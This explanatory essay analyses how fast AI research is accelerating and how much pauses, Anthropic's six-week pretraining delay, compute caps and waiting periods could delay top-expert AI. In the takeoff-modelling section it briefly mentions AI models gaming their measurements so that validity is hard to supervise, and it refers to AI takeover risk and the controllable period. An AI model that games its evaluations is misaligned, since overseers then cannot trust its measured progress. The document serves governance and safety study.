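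The estimate depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and alternative choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from other developers lowers it to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the case also relies on unreleased models. Someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged pace.

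METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

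Lifland and colleagues infer from these figures that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its safety policy. Crossing it requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI's automation of research as a plausible cause. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

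METR measured the pace of progress, not r, but the pace also affects how many months a slowdown gains. If progress stays twice as fast, a constant cut over the same range of capability gains half as many months as it would have at the old rate, whether r is above or below 1.

### Does the speed-up mean that r is above 1?

Davidson treats METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is near, and as moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. The second conclusion depends on how much AI improvements add to research labour, how much that labour adds to total research effort, and how much that effort improves AI in turn.

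Davidson's view has changed most on how much improvements in AI increase research labour. Quality-adjusted research labour grew quickly while the capability index rose by only about two years' worth of progress. Davidson would have expected that much progress to produce a much smaller increase in labour.

Experiments could still limit what the extra labour achieves. On an extreme version of this view, more labour barely helps unless compute growth accelerates too. Progress at Anthropic doubled in pace without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the extreme version. But Davidson finds it more plausible that experiments will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and a twofold speed-up is too small to test that. In a version of the argument published six days earlier, Davidson wrote that the twofold speed-up "rules out" strong bottleneck views, but in the later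 version it is only evidence against the most extreme one.

METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If one of them was that progress got easier, a given amount of effort now improves AI more than forecasters believed. Davidson argues that once progress has sped up, either this link from effort to better AI or another link must be stronger than expected, unless other inputs such as hiring or experiment compute also grew much faster. Anyone who doubts that AI supplied much extra labour should therefore raise their estimate of the link from effort to better AI.

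In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) describes at first largely endorsing METR's findings, then becoming less comfortable with them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause of faster progress, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. Tadepalli considers it extremely likely that Anthropic's experiment compute did grow faster, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more experiments to run. A model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicts that if experiment compute grew at twice its usual trend, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, with no additional help from AI.

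Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made researchers as productive as they report. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff estimated that AI made their own work up to 12 times as fast. Even a 7-fold speed-up would imply that the company should rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to researchers working about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12%.

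That comparison leaves out whatever help researchers already got from GPT-5.2, and it concerns a different company. Tadepalli expects the true effect of AI labour at Anthropic to be somewhat larger. Even so, multiplying 1.24 by 1.11 gives a speed-up of about 1.4. This matches METR's estimate with all developers included but is well below the 1.9 for Anthropic alone. Unless experiment compute grew even faster than Tadepalli supposes, something else must explain the higher estimate, and a larger contribution from AI is an obvious candidate.

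The months a slowdown would gain depend heavily on whether the extra progress came from AI labour or from experiments. If it came mostly from experiments, a developer with fixed compute could not have made it, and r with fixed hardware may still be below 1. A constant cut would then gain more months than one would expect from the recent pace. If it came mostly from AI labour, the feedback is already strong even though people still do part of the research, and the lower estimates of r look less plausible.

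### From AI research to everything else

Even a high r in AI research wouldn't guarantee a short takeoff, because TED-AI has to match top experts in almost every field. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI will soon automate this research, but argue that progress will then depend on data from other fields that AI companies cannot collect quickly. METR's findings are not evidence against that view, so they could lead to a much earlier forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) while leaving the time from SAR to TED-AI as uncertain as before.

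Ron Bodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, quantified a version of this objection by modifying the AI Futures Model. In the modified model, researchers test ideas in small experiments and then run the best one at full scale. Transfer is the part of the gain that survives at full scale, and validity is how well the measured gain corresponds to real value, such as a model's quality in everyday use.

AI can quickly learn to improve transfer, because every full-scale run shows how well the small experiment predicted its results. Validity is harder to supervise because someone has to notice when a model is gaming its measurements, and real-world tests take time. Bodkin therefore assumes that for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI's judgement improves by 3 standard deviations on transfer, the rate the AI Futures Model uses, but by only 0.5 on validity.

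Bodkin's model gives TED-AI in June 2027, a month before the AI Futures Project's median, if both kinds of judgement improve by 3 standard deviations. If progress on validity is slower, the date moves to February 2029. This one assumption about hard-to-measure work delays TED-AI by 20 months, and neither date includes a deliberate slowdown.

A slowdown gains more time with the later TED-AI date. In Bodkin's model, compute grows by about 180% a year, doubling roughly every eight months. Suppose a developer had halved its research share in mid-November 2026, when Bodkin published the model. With an elasticity of one half, the delay under the research clock would be about 2.4 months if TED-AI were otherwise due in June 2027, and about 5.8 months if it were due in February 2029. This is a rough application of Gan's equations to Bodkin's dates, since the clock doesn't represent transfer or validity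 separately.

Bodkin represents pacing differently, as extra work for human researchers who have to understand what the AI is doing and answer for it. This work could add the same number of months to every takeoff, rather than lengthening each by the same proportion. If people needed an extra month to understand each doubling before the next could begin, the ten doublings in the table would take ten months longer whether the takeoff was slowing, steady or accelerating. In the accelerating takeoff, that is almost twice what the developer would gain by halving its research compute, and five of the ten months would fall in the last five doublings. But people may need more than a month per doubling as AI improves, and a developer that allowed them only a month would learn less from the wait.

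## Pausing development or delaying a training run

Pausing stops a developer's work entirely, whereas halving its research compute only slows it to about 71% of full speed. But a 12-month pause can delay dangerous AI by much less than 12 months, because chips and ideas can accumulate while the developer waits.

### What a pause can stop

In a training pause, the developer starts no large training runs, but its researchers keep testing ideas in small experiments with help from existing models. In a full stop, all capability research ends, including the small experiments. A freeze is a full stop in which the developer's compute also stops growing.

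*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) uses "capability pause" to cover both a training pause and a full stop. Under Irving's proposal, a company could define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which disrupts its other work less than a definition agreed with rivals. Researchers would move to alignment and products rather than lose their jobs, and the company could resume training if no other company followed.

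A freeze is harder for a company to carry out alone, because it has committed to most of its compute years in advance. The company would have to leave new chips idle or give them up. Renting them out would not be enough if it could take them back when the pause ended. Outsiders can check a training pause more easily than a full stop, which would also cover small experiments that need far less compute than frontier runs. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, it is much easier to monitor every training run above 10^26 arithmetic operations than every run above 10^20.

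### Anthropic's six-week delay

The reasoning behind Anthropic's recent delay favors slowing AI development over pausing it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states might build AI first and that the world would lose its benefits. But Amodei wants to slow down enough to get through this period safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

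The essay, published on 30 November 2026, announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main reasons for the delay, which were to improve the security around the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary.

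The AI Futures Project ran Anthropic's delay through its takeoff model. Lifland reports a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only 2 to 3 days, assuming research and development continue. Anthropic's delay is a training pause rather than a full stop, in the terms above.

Most of the six weeks is lost because research continues in the meantime. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same takeoff model to study a different policy. They found that researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

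The postponed run also benefits from starting later. If Anthropic's compute doubles every six months, a run postponed by six weeks gets 17% more compute from the same share of the total. If software efficiency doubles every three months, as Davidson and Houlden assume it recently has, the training methods are also about 1.4 times as efficient. Together, these give the run about 1.6 times the effective compute it would have had in November. The next model arrives six weeks late but is better, and the main loss to capability research is six weeks of that model's help. As a rough check, if progress were steady, a delay of 2 to 3 days would mean research went 5 to 7% slower for those six weeks.

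Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. This type of model can miss the value of practical experience. AI Impacts points out that a very large training run goes better if the lab did one a tenth of the size a year earlier, so delaying a run also delays what the lab learns from it. The estimate also covers only the pretraining delay. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Anthropic also moved over 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety projects, which should slow capability research a little further.

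For Anthropic's stated purposes, the six weeks may be worth more than 2 or 3 days. The weights it wants to protect won't exist until the run begins, so its security team has six more weeks to prepare. Alignment researchers also have six more weeks to improve the methods that will shape this model. A takeoff model estimates when a capability will arrive, so it wouldn't distinguish between two labs that reach the same capability on the same day with very different security.

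Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because customers and competitors will notice a model coming out six weeks late even if the company's research is only days behind.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be about to spend the time and compute on their later training stages anyway. Another commenter replied that after such a public statement, someone inside would probably expose a pretence. Neither commenter could verify whether the delay was real. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had raised a related problem in September, after earlier temporary changes to the pace of development. Adler told Fortune (2026) that the world needs predictable pacing that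 outsiders can verify, across all the leading companies, and that one-off decisions to slow down are only a first step.

### A full stop on the research clock

The research clock in Gan's model, which stands still during a full stop, shows how much more such a stop would gain. The results below come from a separate calculation, not reported by Gan, that uses Gan's equations and the same settings as before, with an 18-month takeoff at full speed and compute that doubles every six months.

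Suppose the stop begins s months after AC and lasts P months. Before it, the lab accumulates 2^(s/12) − 1 units. Between the restart and the month T when it reaches TED-AI, it accumulates another 2^(T/12) − 2^((s+P)/12). The two amounts must add up to the 2^(18/12) − 1 units that TED-AI requires, so

2^(T/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(s/12) × (2^(P/12) − 1)

For a 12-month stop, the last bracket equals 1. If the stop begins at AC, 2^(T/12) = 2.83 + 1 = 3.83, so T is 23.2 months, a delay of 5.2 months.

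| 12-month stop begins | Progress from AC to TED-AI at that point | Delay to TED-AI if compute keeps growing | Delay to TED-AI in a freeze | Time from restart to TED-AI if compute keeps growing | The same stretch at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At AC | None | 5.2 months | 12 months | 11.2 months | 18 months |
| Month 6 | 10% | 7.0 months | 12 months | 7.0 months | 12 months |
| Month 12 | 29% | 9.3 months | 12 months | 3.3 months | 6 months |
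| Month 15.1 | 50% | 10.6 months | 12 months | 1.5 months | 2.9 months |
| Just before month 18 | Almost 100% | 12 months | 12 months | Almost none | Almost none |

The lab's compute quadruples during the stop, so it restarts at twice its earlier pace. A lab that stopped at AC has the whole of takeoff to make up lost time at that faster pace. A lab that stopped just before TED-AI has almost no work left to speed up, so its delay remains the full 12 months. In a freeze, the lab restarts with the same chips and at the same pace, so every later date moves back by exactly 12 months.

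The delay from an early stop depends heavily on how fast compute grows. If compute doubled every 12 months instead of every six, and takeoff still lasted 18 months, a 12-month stop at AC would delay TED-AI by 7.6 months. With six-month doubling, the delay would be 7.0 months if the compute elasticity were 0.3 and 2.8 months if the pace were proportional to research compute.

A full stop is more effective when takeoff is shorter, whereas a constant cut is less effective. If takeoff lasted 9 months at full speed, a 12-month stop at AC would delay TED-AI by 8.1 months, because the lab would have less time to use its extra chips. If takeoff lasted 36 months, the delay would be 2.0 months. A 12-month freeze gains 12 months in either case. Stopping therefore has an advantage over cutting the research share by a fixed amount for a developer who fears a fast takeoff but doesn't know how fast it will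 be.

For comparison with Anthropic's delay, the same formula implies that a six-week full stop at AC would delay TED-AI by about 15 days, while a six-week freeze would delay it by the full six weeks. Both figures come from a simpler model than Lifland's and apply to a later date, but they suggest that a training pause loses most of its potential delay because other research continues.

Besides delaying TED-AI, an early stop gives a lab more time with weaker models but less with stronger ones. A lab that stops at AC has 12 months to study and use an AC-level model before anything stronger exists, although TED-AI comes only 5.2 months late. If AI is already useful for alignment at AC, the stop lengthens the controllable period from 18 months to 23.2. If AI becomes useful only halfway to TED-AI, the stop shortens the controllable period from 2.9 months to 2.1, because the lab has more chips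 in the second half of takeoff and passes through it faster. The same stop at the halfway point would lengthen it to 13.5 months.

### The overhang objection

Critics of pauses worry about creating an overhang, where labs could rapidly make their systems more capable once the pause ended. This sudden jump might be more dangerous than the steady progress that the pause interrupted. AI Impacts finds that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if labs suddenly escape the limit and can then largely catch up with where they would have been. For a pause to do net harm, the time lost late in takeoff must also matter more than the time gained earlier.

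Labs can catch up after a pause only if they have stockpiled chips. The table assumes that they keep adding chips at the usual rate, which is reasonable for a one-year pause because they would have ordered most of those chips beforehand. It is less reasonable for a long pause, since AI companies are among the chip industry's largest customers and would have less reason to order more. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, expects a pause to break the momentum of investment and probably cause an AI winter, a long period of low funding and interest in which only the gradual improvement of chips would push AI forward. wolajacy offers this as a reason not to pause, but it is also a reason to expect less overhang, because a pause that frightened investors away would come close to a freeze.

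Labs can also accumulate algorithmic ideas, at least during a pause in training. AI Impacts doubts that they would find these ideas faster than usual, because a lab that could speed up its algorithms research would already have done so, and because some improvements appear only in large training runs.

Labs must also be able to use the stockpile quickly. AI Impacts compares two simple models of progress. In one, an underlying curve keeps rising during the pause and labs jump back to it afterwards, so the pause gains no time in the end. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate and the pause gains its full length. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between. Anthropic's delay gains 2 to 3 days, which is close to complete catch-up, while a full stop at AC gains 5.2 of its 12 months and a freeze gains all 12.

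Catch-up may be slower than the table shows. Under the research clock, a lab can use four times as many chips effectively on the day it restarts. In practice, the lab would be attempting much larger runs without having done the intermediate ones. It would also have missed the revenue, new staff and data that better models would have brought during the pause. AI Impacts concludes that these feedback loops make full catch-up even less realistic.

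The effect of a pause also depends on how it ends. If a limit is stable and labs can't evade it, the chips they could have used make no difference. But a limit can end abruptly if it expires, a court strikes it down, or a government abandons it after a rival's breakthrough. AI Impacts therefore advises policymakers to plan what follows a ceiling on training compute, for example by raising the ceiling gradually. Irving's conditional pause carries some of this risk, because the company would resume as soon as it concluded that nobody was following. Lifland wants to resume only if talks with China fail, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. That would release the overhang more gradually, if the lead over China were large enough.

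There are few clear historical cases of overhang. The land speed record may be the closest. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it rose little more until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers could put them in cars, the record climbed very fast for two years, though not quite back to its old trend. But hardly anyone was spending money on record-breaking cars, and their builders had no influence on the supply of jet engines, whereas AI companies have a large influence on the supply of AI chips.

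Temporary bans also tend to leave restrictions behind. In 1974, leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. When they resumed the experiments after the Asilomar conference of 1975, they worked under strict guidelines, and biology did not speed up enough to make up for the lost months. Cases like these suggest that AI progress would be unlikely to catch up completely after a pause, but none involved a technology that was speeding up its own development.

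The objection is strongest when applied to time late in takeoff. AI Impacts agrees that this time is more valuable for safety, because researchers have stronger models and know more about what dangerous ones look like. In the calculation above, a 12-month stop at AC shortens the rest of takeoff by 6.8 months, with 0.8 months of that coming from the second half. A lab would regret the stop only if it valued those few late weeks very highly or could do almost nothing useful with an AC-level model during the year it gained. The objection is much weaker against a late stop, and it doesn't apply to a freeze as long as the freeze holds.

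### When to pause

By this arithmetic, a late pause is better than an early one because less of takeoff remains in which to catch up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), but he starts from the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths, so more people die with each month of waiting.

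In Bostrom's basic model, the risk of catastrophe at launch starts at p₀ and falls at a constant rate r as safety research advances (here r has nothing to do with the returns to research). The annual death rate is m₀ before launch and m₁ after a successful one. Life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place after

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

years, or at once if the formula gives a negative number. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. With those values and an initial risk of 20%, the formula gives a wait of about 2.6 years if safety work halves the risk every year, by which time the risk is 3.4%. If the risk falls by 90% a year, 1.3 years are enough. If it falls by only 10% a year, the best wait is eight months, since waiting longer achieves too little to justify the deaths.

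Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety progress happens at a constant rate. Before AGI exists, safety researchers can study only its precursors. Once they have the real system, they can probe it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". The fastest progress lasts weeks to months, followed by perhaps a year of somewhat slower progress. After that, the easier problems run out and progress returns to roughly its earlier rate, then falls well below it. For many settings, the best plan is to pause for some months or a small number of years once AGI is ready, and in some scenarios to hurry towards AGI to reach the windfall sooner.

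If developers can test how safe the system is, they should not fix the length of the pause in advance, but launch sooner when tests go well and wait longer when tests go badly. This approach helps only if they are willing to act on bad results.

Bostrom's reasons for pausing late are more widely useful than the estimates of how long to wait. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in extinction risk, and Bostrom leaves that perspective out. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom adds that an overall judgement would have to consider other important factors. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper accelerationist and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. But the claim that a month with the real system is more useful than a month with its precursors depends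 on whether developers can safely study such a system at all, not on whose interests count.

Gan distinguishes state risk, which builds up each month that a lab operates models of a given capability, from step risk, which comes with each gain in capability, however slowly the lab makes it. A pause adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. State risk builds up faster with more capable models, so a year spent just short of TED-AI adds more of it than a year spent at AC. Bostrom also expects the world to become more dangerous around the arrival of AGI, for instance through new biological weapons, which is another reason to keep a late pause short. Better security for model weights, one of the purposes of Anthropic's delay, would make a late pause safer.

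Bostrom thinks pausing too early has a drawback, because people may decide that the pause was pointless and refuse another when it would help more. Carlsmith argues in favor of early restraint that it gives people practice. The takeoff models don't quantify either effect. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use some of its lead to pause, since this needs no new authority to enforce it and ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

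A pause that governments impose could last much longer, and Bostrom worries that it might become permanent if it keeps being extended. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers that risk low, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology with such large benefits. If Grace is right, a pause is more likely to fail by ending too soon. A developer that had paused at AC and was no longer willing to hold back would then go through the rest of takeoff faster than if it had never stopped.

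## Capping the compute spent on capability research

Anthropic's six-week training delay sets its capability research back only a few days because the experiments continue. A cap on research compute would slow the experiments too. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, considers such a cap a much more effective way to slow down. Delaying only the training runs builds up an overhang of unused methods, which China could steal in the meantime.

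*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) makes the most concrete proposal for a cap. AI companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The companies would then move most of their research compute to other uses, such as serving customers. In the example disclosure, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capability research, plus another 2% in customer conversations that later feed into training.

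To produce these figures, a company would log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, on what data and for how many chip-hours. It would convert hours on different kinds of chip into a common unit, and AI classifiers and staff would sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 projects randomly sampled from those the company says do not advance capability. They would like the disclosures to move quickly into financial reports or another channel that carries real liability.

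### The one-year estimate

In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They published quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and they are not very confident in any particular detail of the proposal. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use that year to adopt a more durable policy.

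Gan's research clock offers a rough check on the estimate, although neither Gan nor Larsen and Dean report this calculation. Cutting the research share from 64% to 15% leaves the developer with 23% of its research compute. With a compute elasticity of one half, its pace falls to √(15/64), or 48% of full speed for the same AI and the same total compute. If the cap begins at the Automated Coder (AC), takeoff would last 18 months at full speed and compute doubles every six months, the developer reaches Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) at the month T for which

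√(15/64) × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 2^(18/12) − 1

T is 27.1 months, so the cap delays TED-AI by about 9 months rather than 12. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Change to the assumptions | Delay from cutting the share from 64% to 15% |
|---|---|
| None | 9.1 months |
| Compute grows 180% a year, doubling about every eight months | 10.6 months |
| Compute elasticity is 0.75 | 10.8 months |
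| Both of the above | 13.3 months |
| Compute elasticity is 0.3 | 6.5 months |
| Only six months of takeoff remain at full speed | 4.7 months |
| Compute does not grow | 19.2 months |

Slower compute growth could explain part of the gap. In the AI Futures Model and Bodkin's version of it, compute grows by about 180% a year rather than Gan's 300%. This difference alone adds a month and a half to the delay.

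Research may also respond more strongly to compute than an elasticity of one half implies. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If the cap reduced only the compute for experiments, the pace in this model would be 52% of full speed. But Dean and Larsen's cap also covers the chips that run AI researchers. If AI did all the research and its labour shrank in proportion to those chips, the exponents would add up to 1 and the pace would fall to 23%. The elasticity should therefore rise as AI replaces human researchers, which would make a cap more effective late in takeoff than early.

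A short takeoff gives the cap less time to produce a one-year delay. The AI Futures Project's median date for TED-AI at full speed is July 2027, only six months after the cap would start. For that date, the research clock gives a delay of 7.6 months, even with the slower compute growth and an elasticity of 0.75. The two figures may differ partly because they measure different things, since an intelligence explosion can continue past TED-AI and a slower developer would lose more time as it did. But if TED-AI would otherwise arrive by the middle of 2027, the cap may not delay it until the middle of 2028.

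### A fixed share of a growing total

A 15% cap removes a little over three quarters of the developer's research compute, but the remainder grows as total compute grows. To return to its pre-cap level of research compute, the developer needs 64/15, or about 4.3, times as many chips in total. If compute doubles every six months, that takes 12.6 months. After that, the developer has more research compute than before the cap, though still less than it would have had at full speed. When it reaches TED-AI in month 27, it has more than five times the pre-cap amount.

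The delay therefore cannot exceed 12.6 months, just as the delay from halving the research share cannot exceed six. With compute growing this fast, a one-year delay is close to the most a 15% cap could achieve. If compute instead grows by 180% a year, the limit rises to 16.9 months and a one-year delay looks easier to reach.

A cap on the amount of research compute, rather than the share, would not weaken as total compute grew. If the developer could never use more for research than 15% of the compute it had on the first day, TED-AI would arrive about 47 months late instead of 9. To hold the amount constant, regulators would have to halve the permitted share every six months, to 7.5%, then 3.75%. The 47-month figure is only a rough estimate, because it assumes the same elasticity holds for a far deeper cut than anyone has tested. By the end, a full-speed developer would have been using about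 34 times as much research compute as the capped one.

The delay also depends on how long the cap lasts. If the developer lifted it after a year and moved all the compute back to capability research, TED-AI would arrive only 2.9 months late. To get the 9.1-month delay, the developer has to stay under the cap for the full 27 months, even though it could double its pace at short notice by reassigning chips from other work.

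As with halving the share, most of the delay comes early in takeoff, and 7.0 of the 9.1 months fall in the first quarter of the capability range. If AI becomes useful for alignment only at the halfway point, the cap lengthens the controllable period by about three weeks. The cap's immediate effect can also be an advantage, and *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) recommends combining a cap with a waiting period, whose benefits come later.

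### Does less compute mean slower research?

All these delays depend on the elasticity, which nobody has measured by taking compute away from a frontier developer. Two 2025 studies approach the question from opposite directions.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from METR's time horizon for software tasks, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 while OpenAI's research and training compute also grew at a steady rate. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that software efficiency follows the usual growth equation with experiment compute as the only research input. Eventually, software efficiency grows r times as fast as experiment compute, where r is the returns to research. If training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the growth rate of the time horizon is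 then proportional to that of total research compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

"Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns" uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, an AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown begins.

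The equation has no term for labour, human or artificial. In it, more or better AI researchers can't speed up progress unless they also get more compute for experiments, so it rules out a software-only explosion by assumption. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and consider their forecast accurate only until such an explosion begins, if it ever does. When they added human researchers to the equation as a check, halving compute growth reduced time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But they modelled a human workforce growing by 60% a year, so the check doesn't show how an AI workforce that improves with every model would change the result.

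They also tested one part of the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. The time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the theory predicts, with some levelling off at the top. This supports the link from training compute to capability, but it provides little evidence on whether experiment compute produces better algorithms, the link that a cap on research depends on most. The historical data cannot separate the causes either, because compute grew alongside staff and investment.

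Even if the proportionality holds, it applies to a lasting change in the growth rate. A cap at a fixed share cuts the level of research compute once and leaves its later growth rate unchanged. Under Whitfill and colleagues' equations, the time horizon would eventually return to its old growth rate, with a delay equal to the time research compute takes to grow 4.3-fold. If compute doubles every six months, that delay is again 12.6 months. A 15% cap would not reproduce their multi-year delays, which come from a lasting slowdown in compute growth.

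The opposing evidence comes from Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the capacity of the hardware.

Many important ideas took little compute to develop. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, the architecture behind almost all large language models, with experiments run on one machine. Its eight chips together had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a common AI data-centre chip. Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible compute because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, which researchers could check without training a model. Barnett found that about half of the innovations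 would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight H100s, or to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

That finding concerns whether researchers could have developed an idea at all under a cap, not how soon. Fifteen percent of a frontier developer's compute is far more than eight chips, so almost any single experiment in the catalogue would fit within the cap. The developer would have to run fewer experiments at once, and Barnett doesn't estimate how much that would slow the search. The published figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later work of checking that an idea still works in large models. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully, stopping weak experiments earlier and choosing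 ideas that take less compute to test. The catalogue also counts every innovation equally, whether it made training slightly faster or transformed the field.

However, compute requirements are rising. For innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the number required grew about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware requirements grew about 2.1-fold. If this continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need the capacity of about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might slow progress. But if a developer's compute doubles every six months, the research compute allowed under a 15% cap quadruples each year. That is faster than the growth in what a typical innovation needs, so on Barnett's figures the 15% cap restricts research less over time.

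Tadepalli's more recent argument favours caps. He puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half, rather than METR's 80%, on the assumption that the company gave its more productive researchers more compute to match. If the added compute caused much of the acceleration, taking it away should have a large effect. Anthropic's actual figures for experiment compute would be a better test than an assumption about how a company would spend its money.

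Neither Barnett's catalogue nor Whitfill and colleagues' model gives an elasticity that can be used directly in the research clock. Barnett's evidence makes a low value more plausible for early-stage ideas, but the rising cost of testing them at scale suggests a higher one. For elasticities between 0.3 and 0.75, the delay from a 15% cap ranges from 6.5 to 10.8 months. That range is wide, but even the shortest delay is not trivial.

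### What counts as capability research

A cap also depends on someone deciding which jobs fall under it. Dean and Larsen count any compute that improves capability, including safety work that happens to make models more capable, but they acknowledge many edge cases. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that slows AI progress even if companies rename or rearrange their work to get around it. They also want it to be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on how to apply it.

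Counting everything an AI company does as capability research would meet both requirements. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition, so that companies can use the rest of their compute for safety and the public keeps access to the models. They would still rather count some harmless work as capability research than leave real capability research uncapped.

Hidden capability research would shorten the delay. Suppose a developer reports spending 15% of its compute on capability research but spends another 6% on capability research that it labels as something else. Its true share is 21%, and on the research clock the delay falls from 9.1 months to 6.8. If the hidden work were as large as the reported work, the delay would be 4.5 months. Each mislabelled percentage point matters more under a tighter cap, because it is larger relative to the compute allowed. Dean and Larsen believe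 that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

The delay also depends on what share of compute goes to capability research before the cap. Cutting that share to 15% from the 50% in Gan's own scenario delays TED-AI by 7.4 months. Gan also cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If a regulator counted all of that as capability research, the same cap would imply a delay of 10.0 months, but the lab would have to fit its safety research into the 15% too.

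Westover and Sheffield worry less about work that uses very little compute, since misclassifying it hardly changes the total. But a quarter of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed almost no compute, so a small job classified as product development or safety could still produce a method that speeds up every later training run. A definition based on compute would miss such a job even if auditors counted the chips carefully.

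Some capability research could also move outside the company's records. Lifland points out that a company might do AI research with a model it serves to the public, or with a competitor's model, and bring the results back in. That compute would appear on the disclosure as serving customers, the category that grows most in Dean and Larsen's example, from 19% to 51%. Auditors would therefore have to know what some customers were doing, as well as how the company was using the rest of its chips.

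## Waiting periods before a new model may do AI research

Under a waiting period, a developer may test a new model but may not use it to make future models more capable until a set time after training. Unlike a cap on compute for capability research, this limits which models may help with the research. Forecasters also call it a deployment lag, because the AI doing the research always lags behind the best AI the developer has trained.

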